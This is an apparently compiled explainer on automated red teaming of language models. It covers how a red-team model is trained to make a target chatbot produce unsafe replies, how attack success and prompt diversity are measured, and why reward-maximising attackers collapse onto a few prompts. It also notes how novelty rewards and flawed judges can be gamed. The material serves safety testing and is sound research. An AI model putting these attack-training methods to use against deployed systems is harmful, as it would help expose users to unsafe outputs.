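# Trading attack success against prompt diversity in automated red teaming

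## What do attack success and diversity mean in automated red teaming, and why do they conflict?

Automated red teaming uses one language model to find prompts that make another misbehave. It grew out of manual red teaming, in which a developer pays people to provoke a chatbot into producing insults, leaking private data or giving dangerous advice before its public release. Human testers cost money and can write only a limited number of prompts, while a language model can write hundreds of thousands, and a developer can train it to write more effective ones. The prompts that work show the developer where the chatbot fails, and the developer can use them as training data to fix those failures.

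Researchers compare automated red teaming methods on how often their prompts succeed and how much the prompts differ. Methods with very high success rates often produce prompts that are too similar.

### The red-teaming loop

Three models take part. The red-team model writes the attack prompts, the target model is the one under attack, and the judge is a classifier or language model that scores how unsafe the target's response is. One round runs as follows:

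1. The red-team model receives an instruction or a piece of seed text and writes an attack prompt.
2. The target model answers the prompt.
3. The judge scores the answer, usually with a number between 0 and 1.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the red-team model so that high-scoring prompts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

The first three steps are enough for a usable method, since a tester can sample many prompts and keep the ones that work. The fourth step turns the loop into reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward. None of the steps requires access to the target's internal workings.

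In Tava's (2026) experiments at Microsoft, reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the red-team model wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests in each round, and the judge marked each of the 1,536 responses as a success or a failure. The algorithm then compared the 16 prompts for each request and made the model more likely to write those that succeeded where others failed. If all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, the request contributed nothing to the update.

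### The two measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts whose responses the judge scores above a set cut-off. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets the cut-off at 0.5, so if 620 prompts in 1,000 draw responses above it, the ASR is 62%. A response that scores 0.96 counts the same as one that scores 0.83.

Prompt diversity is how much the attack prompts in a set differ from one another, either in wording (lexical diversity) or in meaning (semantic diversity). Prompts can become more similar in meaning while staying about as varied in wording. In a follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava tracked the prompts that a red-team model wrote for the same request. The overlap in three-word sequences barely changed during training, while the average distance between the prompts' embeddings, which are numerical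 representations of meaning, fell by about half. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, describes a related problem in which a red-team model can satisfy a diversity term in its training by rewording a few strategies. The next section gives the formulas for these measures.

A tester needs both attack success and diversity. Suppose 900 prompts out of 1,000 succeed and all rephrase one trick. The developer learns of one weakness, which the first success had already exposed. Suppose instead that the 1,000 prompts cover unrelated subjects and the target refuses every one. The developer has some evidence that the target is safe on prompts of that sort, but has found no weakness.

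Real methods come close to both extremes. When Zhao and colleagues attacked a small chat model, plain reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 0.885, but its successful prompts scored only 0.037 on a measure of lexical diversity, where higher scores mean more varied prompts. Sampling from the red-team model without training it produced successful prompts that scored 0.533, but only about one prompt in a thousand succeeded.

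Diversity also matters when successful prompts are used to make the target safer. Zhao and colleagues paired successful prompts from three methods with refusals and trained separate copies of the target on each method's set. The copies trained on the most varied prompts were best at resisting attacks from outside benchmarks, and the researchers think broader coverage is the likely reason.

### Why maximising success reduces diversity

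Plain reinforcement learning maximises the expected score, which is the average score of the prompts the red-team model writes, weighted by how often it writes each one. If a model writes three prompts equally often and they score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, its average is 0.7. The third prompt pulls the average down, so training removes it. The average is then 0.9 whether the model alternates between the other two or only ever writes one of them. Maximising the expected score therefore penalises every prompt that scores below the best one and gives no reward for keeping a second prompt that is just as good.

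Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, state the general result that when the objective is expected reward alone, the optimal language model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or only on the top-scoring texts if several tie. Searching better during training would not change this optimum, even if training sampled uniformly from all possible texts.

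That result allows a model to keep several tied prompts, but the way training proceeds makes this unlikely. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a simplified learner choosing among a fixed list of options ends up with only one of them with probability 1, under two common training algorithms with a small enough step size. At each update, an option that is already likelier gains more on average, so if one of several equally good options gets ahead by chance, its lead tends to grow. Similarly, according to *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), once red-teaming training has found a few effective prompts, it reinforces them, and nothing directs the model towards new ones. Researchers call this outcome mode collapse.

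The proof assumes training without a KL penalty, which penalizes the red-team model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the same model before training. The optimum that Korbak and colleagues derive implies that, with the penalty, two prompts with the same score keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference model. The penalty also reduces the reward the model achieves, by an amount that depends on the penalty's weight.

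Tava's experiments show the narrowing in a recent system. Tava rewarded only success, with a very small KL penalty, and trained the target to refuse as the attacks improved. It then tested the red-team model against the original target on 26 requests that the model had not trained on. Over 24 updates in each of three runs, the share of requests on which the first prompt succeeded rose from 4% to 73%, from 0% to 58% and from 0% to 81%. The average embedding distance between prompts for the same request fell to 64%, 60% and 62% of its starting value. Part of this decline occurred because the prompts got longer, and longer prompts tend to lie closer together in the embedding space. Among prompts of similar length, the distance fell to 72%, 67% and 71% of its starting value.

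In two of the three runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value before it fell. An untrained red-team model has few successes to repeat, so attack success and diversity can both improve for a while.

In the follow-up, Tava investigated where the narrowing starts. One possible cause was the target, which learns to refuse familiar attacks and might leave only a few that still work. Tava ran the loop once with a target that never changed. Diversity fell sooner, and by the 24th update it was at 52% of its starting value, compared with 55% when the target kept training. Successful prompts were also closer together than the full set of prompts in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. A prompt was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its nearest neighbour in the previous round had succeeded. Training toward success therefore draws prompts into a cluster. These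 results fit the theory but don't amount to a test of it, because each condition had only one run and none changed the reward.

### Operating points and the Pareto frontier

An operating point is the pair of success and diversity values that a method reaches at one setting. Picture a plot with ASR on the horizontal axis and diversity, from 0 to 1, on the vertical axis, so that the ideal method would sit in the top right corner. Four invented methods appear on it:

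- Method A has an ASR of 10% and a diversity of 0.90, at the upper left.
- Method B has 50% and 0.70, near the middle.
- Method C has 85% and 0.30, at the lower right.
- Method D has 45% and 0.50, below B and slightly to its left.

One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B beats D on both, so B dominates D, and a tester who cares only about these two measures has no reason to use D. None of A, B and C dominates another, because each gain in success comes with a loss of diversity. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of operating points that no available alternative dominates. Ranking them requires deciding how much diversity a given gain in success is worth, which the plot does not show.

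Most methods have a setting that shifts their operating point. Suppose that changing B's setting moves it from 50% success and 0.70 diversity to 65% and 0.55. B has moved along a frontier, exchanging diversity for success in a trade that the method already allowed. Now suppose that a new method, E, reaches 65% and 0.65. Compared with B at its original setting, E seems to make another trade, with more success and less diversity. But compared with B at 65%, E has the same success and more diversity, so it has moved the frontier outward. The tester can see this difference only by trying B at several settings.

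Hong and colleagues found that increasing diversity lowered attack success in some cases but not in others. Raising the weight of the KL penalty gave more varied prompts and fewer successes, and lowering it did the reverse, since a model held close to its reference is only as good at attacking as the reference was. Adding rewards for novelty increased diversity at about the same success rate on a text-continuation task, and increased both diversity and success against two instruction-following models. The researchers suggest that effective prompts were harder to find for those two models, so a model pushed to explore found more of them. A search that settles early on one prompt can miss better ones, and in that case more diversity doesn't reduce success.

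Whether a tester sees a trade-off can also depend on which success rate they plot against diversity. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity term to training slightly lowered attack success within the training domain and raised it outside. A plot using in-domain success would show a trade-off, while one using out-of-domain success would show both measures improving. The term was also unreliable, as training collapsed with some other settings.

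### The first comparison

Research on this trade-off in language models goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), written mainly at DeepMind. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and the red-team model was also Gopher. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive dialogue.

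They compared four ways of producing questions. Zero-shot prompting asked the red-team model for a list of questions without giving it examples. Few-shot prompting added examples from the zero-shot questions, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. Supervised learning trained the model on the questions that had worked. Reinforcement learning started from the supervised model and trained it to maximise the judge's score. It included a KL penalty, tried at three weights, to prevent the model from collapsing onto one question. For reference, they used questions by paid human adversaries from an existing dataset.

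The table gives their results. Self-BLEU measures how much the questions overlap in wording, so a lower value means more diversity. The last column gives the share of questions that were themselves offensive.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 280B | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot, 280B | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised, 280B | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
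| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |
| Zero-shot, 7B | 4.3% | 32.5 | 4.8% |
| Few-shot, 7B, strongest preference | 13.4% | 33.7 | 36.1% |

The three rows for reinforcement learning show a tradeoff between attack success and diversity. As the KL weight fell from 0.4 to 0.3, offensive replies tripled, but the questions became more alike, with Self-BLEU rising from 51.8 to 84.4. At the lowest weight, 78% of the questions contained the same word. The zero-shot method failed far more often, but its half a million questions still produced 18,444 offensive replies.

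Perez and colleagues observed that zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting, reinforcement learning and the human questions formed a Pareto frontier between attack success and diversity. Supervised learning was not on the frontier because the human questions beat it on both measures.

The last two rows come from a smaller red-team model with 7 billion parameters. Strengthening the preference for successful examples raised offensive replies from 4.3% to 13.4%, while Self-BLEU barely changed. The resulting point dominates the human questions and every 280B method except reinforcement learning, so the frontier moved outward without any training of the red-team model. The two-axis plot doesn't show that more than a third of the questions were now offensive themselves, compared with about one in twenty for the same model without examples. This makes the gain less useful to a tester who wants to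 know how a chatbot treats polite users.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the comparison on a small scale with a GPT-2 model. Zero-shot prompting drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of 37.00. Reinforcement learning that started from a model trained on few-shot questions raised those figures to 68.91% and 59.48. When it started from a model trained on zero-shot questions, they were 4.15% and 38.81. The same algorithm therefore produced either a high success rate with low diversity or a low success rate with high diversity, depending on the model it started from.

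## How are success and diversity measured, and how does each choice move the result?

An operating point consists of a success rate and a diversity score, and researchers calculate each in several ways. The same training run can have a success rate of 45% under one procedure and 90% under another. Diversity scores vary even more, because some measures compare the wording of prompts, others compare their meaning, and others count groups of similar prompts.

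### Attack success rate

Suppose a red-team model writes N prompts, and the judge gives the target's response to prompt i the score R(yᵢ). With a cut-off τ, the attack success rate is:

ASR(τ) = (number of prompts with R(yᵢ) ≥ τ) / N

The formula does not specify which judge gives the scores, where the cut-off lies, which prompts count towards N or how many responses the target gives to each prompt. Hong et al. and Zhao et al. count every prompt that the red-team model wrote during training. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) instead uses new prompts drawn from the model after training.

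| Source | Prompts counted | Judge in the main experiments | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | All from training: 100,000 for text continuation, 40,000 for instruction following | Hate-speech classifier | A range of values between 0 and 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | All from training: 512,000 | Toxicity classifier | 0.5 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 1,024 from the trained model | Llama Guard 3 | 0.5, for the average score of five responses |

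Judges make mistakes, and a harmless response with a high score counts as a successful attack. Hong and colleagues attacked the chat version of Llama 2, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies, and reported 196 prompts whose responses a classifier labelled toxic. Some of the responses they print look harmless. The classifier gave a toxicity score of 94% to a reply explaining that a language model can't become a doctor, and 51% to one that wrongly denied that college football was a real activity. Zhao and colleagues used the same classifier, and in one of their examples it gave 79% to a polite refusal to define an insult. With a cut-off of 50%, all three responses would count as successful attacks.

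That classifier scores the response alone. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the target wrote at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per response, so the judge often had only a fragment to score. Llama Guard 2, which they tried as an alternative judge, takes both the prompt and the response as input.

Changing the judge can also affect some methods more than others. When Kwon and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma, the ASR of their own method stayed near 93%, while that of Jailbreak-R1, another group's red-team model, fell from 7.4% to 2.6%.

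Some researchers use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to decide whether each response was unsafe. GPT-4o also wrote the attack prompts and was one of the six targets, so in part of the experiments one model filled all three roles.

Raising the cut-off can only lower the ASR or leave it unchanged, but the size of the drop depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose every response to method X scores 0.6, while half the responses to method Y score 0.95 and the other half 0.1. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers X's ASR from 100% to 0% but leaves Y's at 50%. Y's responses needn't be more harmful, though. As Zhao and colleagues point out, classifier scores often represent confidence, so a higher cut-off may only select the responses that the classifier is surer about.

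Measuring the success rate over all the prompts generated during training gives a different figure from sampling the final model. Suppose the success rate rises steadily from 0% to 90% during training. The rate over the whole run is 45%, while the final model succeeds 90% of the time. If training then continues at 90% for the same length of time, the rate over the whole run rises to 67.5%, although the final model is no better.

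The length of training therefore affects the comparison. Hong and colleagues trained every method for as many epochs as the fastest one took to keep its average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row. Early failures made up a larger share of the total for methods that learned more slowly.

The more useful count depends on what the tester wants to keep. Zhao and colleagues regard the prompts as the main product of red teaming, and a tester who collects every prompt from training should count them all. A tester who plans to reuse the red-team model needs to know how the final model performs. The choice also affects measured diversity. If a model moves from one subject to another during training, the collected prompts will be varied even if it only ever writes about one subject at a time, but samples from the final model would show only the last subject.

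Language models usually give different responses to the same prompt, so the number of responses scored also affects the measured success rate. Suppose five responses to a prompt score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.42, and the prompt fails under Kwon and colleagues' rule. A tester who drew one of these responses at random would record a success two times in five.

### Differences in wording

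Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams (sequences of n words) also occur in a set of reference texts. To calculate it, a tester takes each prompt in turn, uses all the other prompts as references and averages the results. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a diversity score between 0 and 1:

Self-BLEUₙ(X) = average over prompts x in X of BLEUₙ(x, all other prompts in X)

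Wording diversity = 1 − (Self-BLEU₂ + Self-BLEU₃ + Self-BLEU₄ + Self-BLEU₅) / 4

After the subtraction, higher scores mean more diversity, whereas lower Self-BLEU scores meant more diversity in the previous section's table from Perez and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues label their column "Self-BLEU" but report the subtracted version.

The measure rates two prompts as different if they make the same request in different words, and as similar if they put unrelated subjects into one template. Random strings of words also score as highly diverse, which is one reason to pair the measure with a fluency check. Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used a separate classifier to discourage gibberish.

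Self-BLEU handles duplicates badly. Suppose a set of 1,000 prompts consists of 500 different prompts, each appearing twice. Every prompt has a perfect match, so the diversity score is 0, the same as for 1,000 copies of a single prompt. Larger sets also tend to score lower, because each prompt is compared with more texts and is more likely to match one.

Longer prompts can instead score as more varied, even if the extra words are padding. Suppose all the prompts share a ten-word opening. If each prompt adds ten words of its own, 9 of its 19 adjacent word pairs match the other prompts. With forty added words, only 9 of 49 match.

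Distinct-k is simpler:

Distinct-k(X) = (number of different k-word sequences in X) / (total number of k-word sequences in X)

Zhao and colleagues describe distinct-k as insensitive to sentence length because it divides by the total number of sequences. This is probably too strong, since common words recur and twice as much text seldom contains twice as many different words. Distinct-1 therefore tends to fall as prompts get longer or more numerous. Distinct-k also ignores how often each sequence appears. If a set of 100 word pairs contains only 10 distinct pairs, distinct-2 is 0.1 whether each appears ten times or one appears 91 times and the other nine once each. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report entropy-k, which accounts for these frequencies.

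### Differences in meaning

Measures of meaning start with an embedding model, which turns each prompt x into a list of numbers φ(x). The cosine similarity of two prompts is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

Mean cosine distance = 1 − average of cos(x, x′) over all pairs of prompts in X

The score lies between 0 and 2. Zhao and colleagues print a formula that divides the sum over pairs by the number of prompts, which would give a score far below 0 for a large set of similar prompts. They describe the score as positive and call it an average, so they presumably divided by the number of pairs.

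Mean cosine distance depends on the embedding model and on prompt length. As the previous section mentioned, Tava found that longer prompts tend to lie closer together, so part of an apparent loss of diversity can come from length alone. An average also says little about how the prompts are arranged. Compare two sets of 100 prompts:

- Set P contains 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of an unrelated one. The distance is 0 within each group and 1 between the groups, so the mean is 0.505.
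- Set Q contains 100 different prompts, and every pair is at a distance of 0.5. The mean is 0.5.

P scores slightly higher, although it contains only two different prompts.

The Vendi score can tell P and Q apart. It estimates the effective number of different prompts in a set, in three steps:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of prompts and put the results in a table with n rows and n columns. The similarity of a prompt to itself is 1.
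2. Divide every entry by n and find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. If the set consists of unrelated groups of identical prompts, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares of the set.
3. Calculate Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting any eigenvalue of 0 as contributing nothing.

If all the prompts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is exp(0) = 1. If all n prompts are unrelated, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Set P has two eigenvalues of 0.5, so its score is 2. Set Q scores about 19 because its prompts are all different but still fairly similar.

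The quality of the score depends on the similarities used to calculate it. Zhao and colleagues calculate one version from n-grams and another from embeddings, so each has the limitations of its source. The maximum score also equals the size of the set, so a score from 100 prompts isn't comparable with one from 1,000. Zhao and colleagues use 1,000 sentences each time. Their published values run from 0.004 to 0.969, but the formula can't give less than 1, so they must be on another scale and are not counts of prompts.

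### Counting unique attacks

Kwon and colleagues take the successful prompts among the 1,024 samples, group similar ones using greedy clustering at a threshold of 0.7, and call the number of clusters "unique attacks". Greedy clustering usually goes through the prompts one at a time, adding each to an existing cluster if it is similar enough to that cluster's representative and starting a new cluster otherwise. Raising the similarity threshold makes it harder to join a cluster, so the number of clusters goes up.

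The number of unique attacks depends on both success and diversity, since a method can't have more unique attacks than successes. In one run, Jailbreak-R1 had 79 successes in 78 clusters, so nearly every success was different and the low success rate limited the count. An ordinary GFlowNet, which trains the red-team model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, had 962 successes in only 15 clusters.

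The number of clusters shows how many different attacks a tester finds in a fixed number of attempts. Comparing counts from different numbers of attempts would be misleading, because more attempts can reveal more clusters. The count also ignores cluster size. A set with 950 prompts in one cluster and one prompt in each of 26 others has 27 unique attacks, the same as a set with its prompts spread evenly over 27 clusters.

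The choice of clustering algorithm can matter a lot. Kwon and colleagues repeated the count with two others: Louvain, which finds groups in a network of similar prompts, and HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions.

| Method, one run each | Successes | Greedy | Louvain | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 78 | 8 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 88 | 81 |

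HDBSCAN does not treat an isolated prompt as a cluster, so its count leaves out most scattered successes. This makes it suitable for a tester who wants to know how many weaknesses the red-team model finds repeatedly, while the greedy count is more useful to a tester who considers a single success a discovery.

### Why researchers leave out the failures

A red-team model could get a high diversity score by writing harmless prompts about many subjects. Hong et al. and Zhao et al. therefore calculate diversity only over the prompts whose responses pass the cut-off.

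Suppose a model writes 100 prompts of equal length. Ninety fail, and these share no word sequences and are unrelated in meaning. The other ten succeed, but they are all copies of one prompt, which is unlike any of the failures. The table gives the scores for all 100 prompts and for the ten successes alone.

| Measure | All 100 prompts | 10 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Self-BLEU | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.99 | 0 |
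| Vendi score | 79 | 1 |
| Distinct-k | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Clusters | 91 | 1 |

The tester has found only one attack, although the set as a whole looks very diverse. Distinct-k for the successes is 0.10 because they are ten copies of that attack. With 100 copies it would be 0.01, even though the tester would still have found one attack.

When diversity is measured only over successful prompts, it depends on the judge and the cut-off for success. A judge that wrongly scores harmless responses as unsafe adds their prompts to the set, which raises the diversity score if the errors occur on many subjects. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma cut Jailbreak-R1's unique attacks from 75 to 23, averaged over three runs, mainly because far fewer of its prompts still counted as successes.

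### Comparing sets of different sizes

Methods with different success rates produce different numbers of successful prompts, and several of the diversity measures change with that number. Hong and colleagues control for this by resampling. At each cut-off, they draw 100 random subsets of 100 successful prompts, calculate the diversity of each subset and average the results, so every score describes a set of 100 prompts however many successes the method had.

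The resampled score estimates how varied 100 successes are likely to be, not how many different attacks the full set contains. Suppose one method has found 5,000 unrelated prompts and another 50,000, and each method writes all its prompts equally often. A random subset of 100 successes contains about one repeated pair on average for the first method and about a tenth of a pair for the second. The two methods therefore get almost the same score, although the second has found ten times as many attacks.

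Resampling doesn't help much when there are few successes to draw from. In one experiment by Hong and colleagues, plain reinforcement learning had high diversity at success cut-offs that few of its prompts passed. They comment that high diversity with low success does not generally make a method effective.

The results for zero-shot sampling in Zhao and colleagues are especially hard to interpret. Zero-shot sampling had an ASR of 0.001, and its few successes were far more varied in wording than those of plain reinforcement learning. But they were less varied in meaning, with a mean cosine distance of 0.018 compared with 0.031 for reinforcement learning.

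If zero-shot sampling had the same 512,000 attempts as the trained models, its ASR of 0.001 would mean about 512 successes, or 256 to 768 allowing for rounding. That is fewer than the 1,000 sentences Zhao and colleagues use to calculate the Vendi score. Reinforcement learning would have had about 453,000 successes.

Judge errors matter more when the ASR is this low. If the judge wrongly scored one harmless response in a thousand as unsafe, those errors alone would produce an ASR of 0.001, and the diversity scores would describe only the prompts whose responses were misjudged. The same error rate would hardly affect a method with an ASR of 0.885. Zhao and colleagues put zero-shot sampling in its own group because its success rate was so low.

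### Checking diversity scores in other ways

Researchers often train a red-team model on the same metric they later use to evaluate it. Hong and colleagues reward low Self-BLEU and low cosine similarity during training and report both as results. Zhao and colleagues use the same embedding model for the reward and the evaluation. A good score shows the training achieved its aim, but is weaker evidence that the prompts expose more vulnerabilities.

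An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a reward resembling one diversity measure can raise that measure while lowering others. They normally reward a prompt for its distance from the 16 most similar earlier prompts. When they instead rewarded distance from all earlier prompts, which is closer to what mean cosine distance measures, mean cosine distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but wording diversity fell from 0.834 to 0.792 and both Vendi scores also fell. These differences are small compared with the variation between the three runs, so the evidence is weak.

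Researchers can also compare the prompts with an outside standard. Zhao and colleagues measured how closely the n-grams in their prompts matched those in an existing dataset of toxic queries. Zero-shot sampling came closest, with a BLEU score of 0.170, while no trained method exceeded 0.070. But zero-shot sampling almost never succeeded, so resemblance to such a dataset is poor evidence that a method finds weaknesses.

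Kwon and colleagues counted how many of Llama Guard's harm categories each method covered. Their own method and Jailbreak-R1 both covered seven, although theirs averaged 134 unique attacks and Jailbreak-R1 averaged 75, so the categories are too broad to show the difference. The labels also depend on the judge, which classified as violent crime most of the attacks that the researchers would have classified as sexual crime.

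Kwon and colleagues also tested coverage without comparing the texts, by training a copy of the target to refuse one method's attacks and then attacking it with another method. If the second method still succeeds, it has probably found weaknesses that the first one missed. A copy trained to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks still gave unsafe responses to 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, while a copy trained to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks gave unsafe responses to only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts.

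This test needs no embedding model or clustering threshold, though it still relies on a judge. It also favours methods with high success rates. Kwon and colleagues trained each copy on roughly 900 attacks, and when a method had too few successes, they repeated its prompts to reach a similar total. The copy trained against Jailbreak-R1 was therefore trained on far fewer than 900 different prompts, and its weaker defence could be due to a shortage of successful attacks as much as a lack of variety among them.

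## How does a weighted sum of rewards set the balance?

The simplest way to train a red-team model for both attack success and prompt diversity is to reward a weighted sum of the two, with fixed weights. Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven red teaming (CRT) does this. Training maximises the sum, so the weights determine how much success the model trades for diversity.

### The plain objective

CRT extends an objective that Perez and colleagues had used. Given an input z, the red-team model π writes a prompt x, and the target gives a response y. Training maximises the average of:

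R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R(y) is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. The second term is the KL penalty, with weight β and reference model π_ref. Each prompt adds β · ln(π(x|z) / π_ref(x|z)) to the penalty, so the amount depends on how much likelier training has made that prompt.

Hong and colleagues set the penalty weight β to 0.001. If training makes a prompt a million times more likely than it was under the reference model, the penalty is about 0.014, while a successful prompt can score close to 1. At this weight, the penalty does little to stop a model from repeating a prompt that works.

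### The terms that CRT adds

CRT keeps both terms and adds four more:

R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · ln π(x|z) + λ_B · B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ_C · B_cos(x) + G(x)

| Term | What earns more reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, R(y) | A response that the judge considers more unsafe | 1 |
| KL penalty | Staying close to the reference model | 0.001 |
| Entropy bonus, −ln π(x\|z) | Spreading probability over many prompts | 0.01 |
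| Self-BLEU novelty, B_SelfBLEU(x) | Wording unlike that of earlier prompts | 1.0 |
| Embedding novelty, B_cos(x) | Meaning unlike that of earlier prompts | 1.0 |
| Fluency term, G(x) | Text that a classifier does not consider gibberish | 1 |

Hong and colleagues used the fluency term only when attacking instruction-following models, and they applied it to the competing methods too. The term is the negative of the probability that the text is gibberish, and all the methods easily learned to satisfy it.

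The entropy bonus is larger for prompts that the model is less likely to write. If a prompt has ten tokens and the model gave each a 10% probability, ln π(x|z) is about −23, so the bonus at a weight of 0.01 is about 0.23.

The entropy bonus overlaps with the KL penalty. According to *PISmith* (2026), a study of prompt injection, the KL penalty both rewards randomness, which helps a red-team model find rare attacks, and pulls the model towards a reference model with little ability to attack. *PISmith* replaces the penalty with a pure entropy bonus. CRT keeps the penalty but gives the entropy bonus ten times the penalty's weight.

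The effect of these weights can be calculated by leaving out the novelty rewards and finding the distribution that maximises the rest. The best model writes each prompt with a probability proportional to:

π_ref(x|z)^(β / (β + λ_E)) · exp(R / (β + λ_E))

Suppose two prompts have the same score, but the reference model writes one 1,000 times as often as the other. At the optimum, the KL penalty alone keeps that ratio at 1,000 to 1, while CRT's weights reduce it to about 1.9 to 1. But if the reference model writes two prompts equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimal model under CRT's weights writes that one about 9,000 times as often. The entropy bonus therefore makes prompts with equal scores about equally likely, but does little for a prompt that scores noticeably below the best. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows why a small entropy bonus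 cannot preserve much variety by itself.

Unlike the entropy bonus, the novelty rewards depend on what the model has already written. During training, CRT stores every prompt and compares each new one with the whole collection. Self-BLEU novelty is the negative of the overlap in word sequences, and embedding novelty is the negative of the cosine similarity between embeddings. A model that cycles through the same 50 prompts gets the same entropy bonus every round, but its novelty reward falls once those prompts are in the collection.

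Hong and colleagues write the embedding reward as a sum over all earlier prompts. With 10,000 earlier prompts and an average similarity of 0.3, the reward would be −3,000, and the judge's score would make no practical difference. They also describe the reward as bounded on the same scale as the score, so they presumably used an average. A weakness of using an average is that each new prompt changes it less as the collection grows (see the next section).

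### The weights as an exchange rate

A weight on novelty is a price, stated in units of the judge's score. To see this, take a simplified reward with one novelty term, on a scale from 0 for an exact repeat to 1 for a prompt unlike anything before:

Total = score + λ · novelty

Suppose the model can write a familiar prompt that scores 0.95 or a novel one that scores 0.70.

| Prompt | Score | Novelty | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1.0 |
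|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Novel | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.30 |

Training favours the familiar prompt at the lower weight and the novel one at the higher weight. The preference switches at λ = 0.5, where the novel prompt's extra 0.50 of novelty adds 0.25 to its reward, offsetting its 0.25 lower score.

With a success cut-off of 0.5, both prompts count as successful attacks, so preferring the novel one doesn't lower ASR. But the sum doesn't require a minimum level of success. A third prompt that scores 0.10 and has a novelty of 1.00 totals 1.10 at the higher weight, which is more than the familiar prompt's total, even though the attack failed. If many such prompts exist, the model can get a good reward by writing original prompts that the target answers harmlessly.

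The exchange rate between success and novelty matters only when the model must give up some of one to gain more of the other. A novel prompt that scores 0.95 earns a higher total reward than all three at either weight. If a novelty reward leads the model to such prompts, success and diversity rise together.

### How CRT performed

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, as the red-team model in all their experiments. They ran each method with three random seeds in the main experiments and compared CRT with four others:

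- plain reinforcement learning with the judge's score and the KL penalty;
- the same with a reward for varied responses from the target, following Casper and colleagues (2023);
- zero-shot prompting;
- few-shot prompting.

In the text-continuation task, the red-team model received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. The target, GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews, then continued the text. CRT succeeded about as often as the other two reinforcement learning methods, and its successful prompts were clearly the most varied in wording and meaning.

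In the instruction-following task, the red-team model received three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth. The targets were GPT2-alpaca, a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, and Dolly-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. CRT beat the other methods on both success and diversity on this task.

Rewarding varied responses worked less well than rewarding varied prompts. Against Dolly-v2-7B, it even produced less varied responses than CRT did. Hong and colleagues suspect this happened because the reward covered only the current batch, so the red-team model could keep eliciting responses it had already elicited in earlier batches.

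They also tried two stronger targets, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, with 120,000 prompts against each. CRT's success rate was comparable with that of the other methods, but the researchers reported that it found about 50,000 distinct prompts whose responses scored above 0.9, while the other methods found around 500. Against Vicuna-7B, the method that rewards varied responses had a higher success rate than CRT, but most of its successful prompts were exact copies.

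Four runs of plain reinforcement learning against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, differing only in their random seed, found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 distinct prompts above the 0.9 cut-off. Two of the runs had many successes and little diversity, and the other two had the reverse. The weights alone therefore do not determine the balance between attack success and diversity.

Some of the successes may be errors by the judge. Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to classify 3,000 responses from each method in the Dolly-v2-7B experiment. They report that GPT-4 agreed with 71% of the judge's toxic labels, but the rate calculated from their accompanying table is only 53%. By either figure, a large minority of the apparent successes were doubtful. A model rewarded for exploring also has more chances to find the kinds of text that mislead its judge.

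### Changing the weights

The comparison with plain reinforcement learning would be unfair if that method could do as well with different settings. Hong and colleagues checked this on the text-continuation task with two settings that testers commonly use to increase diversity.
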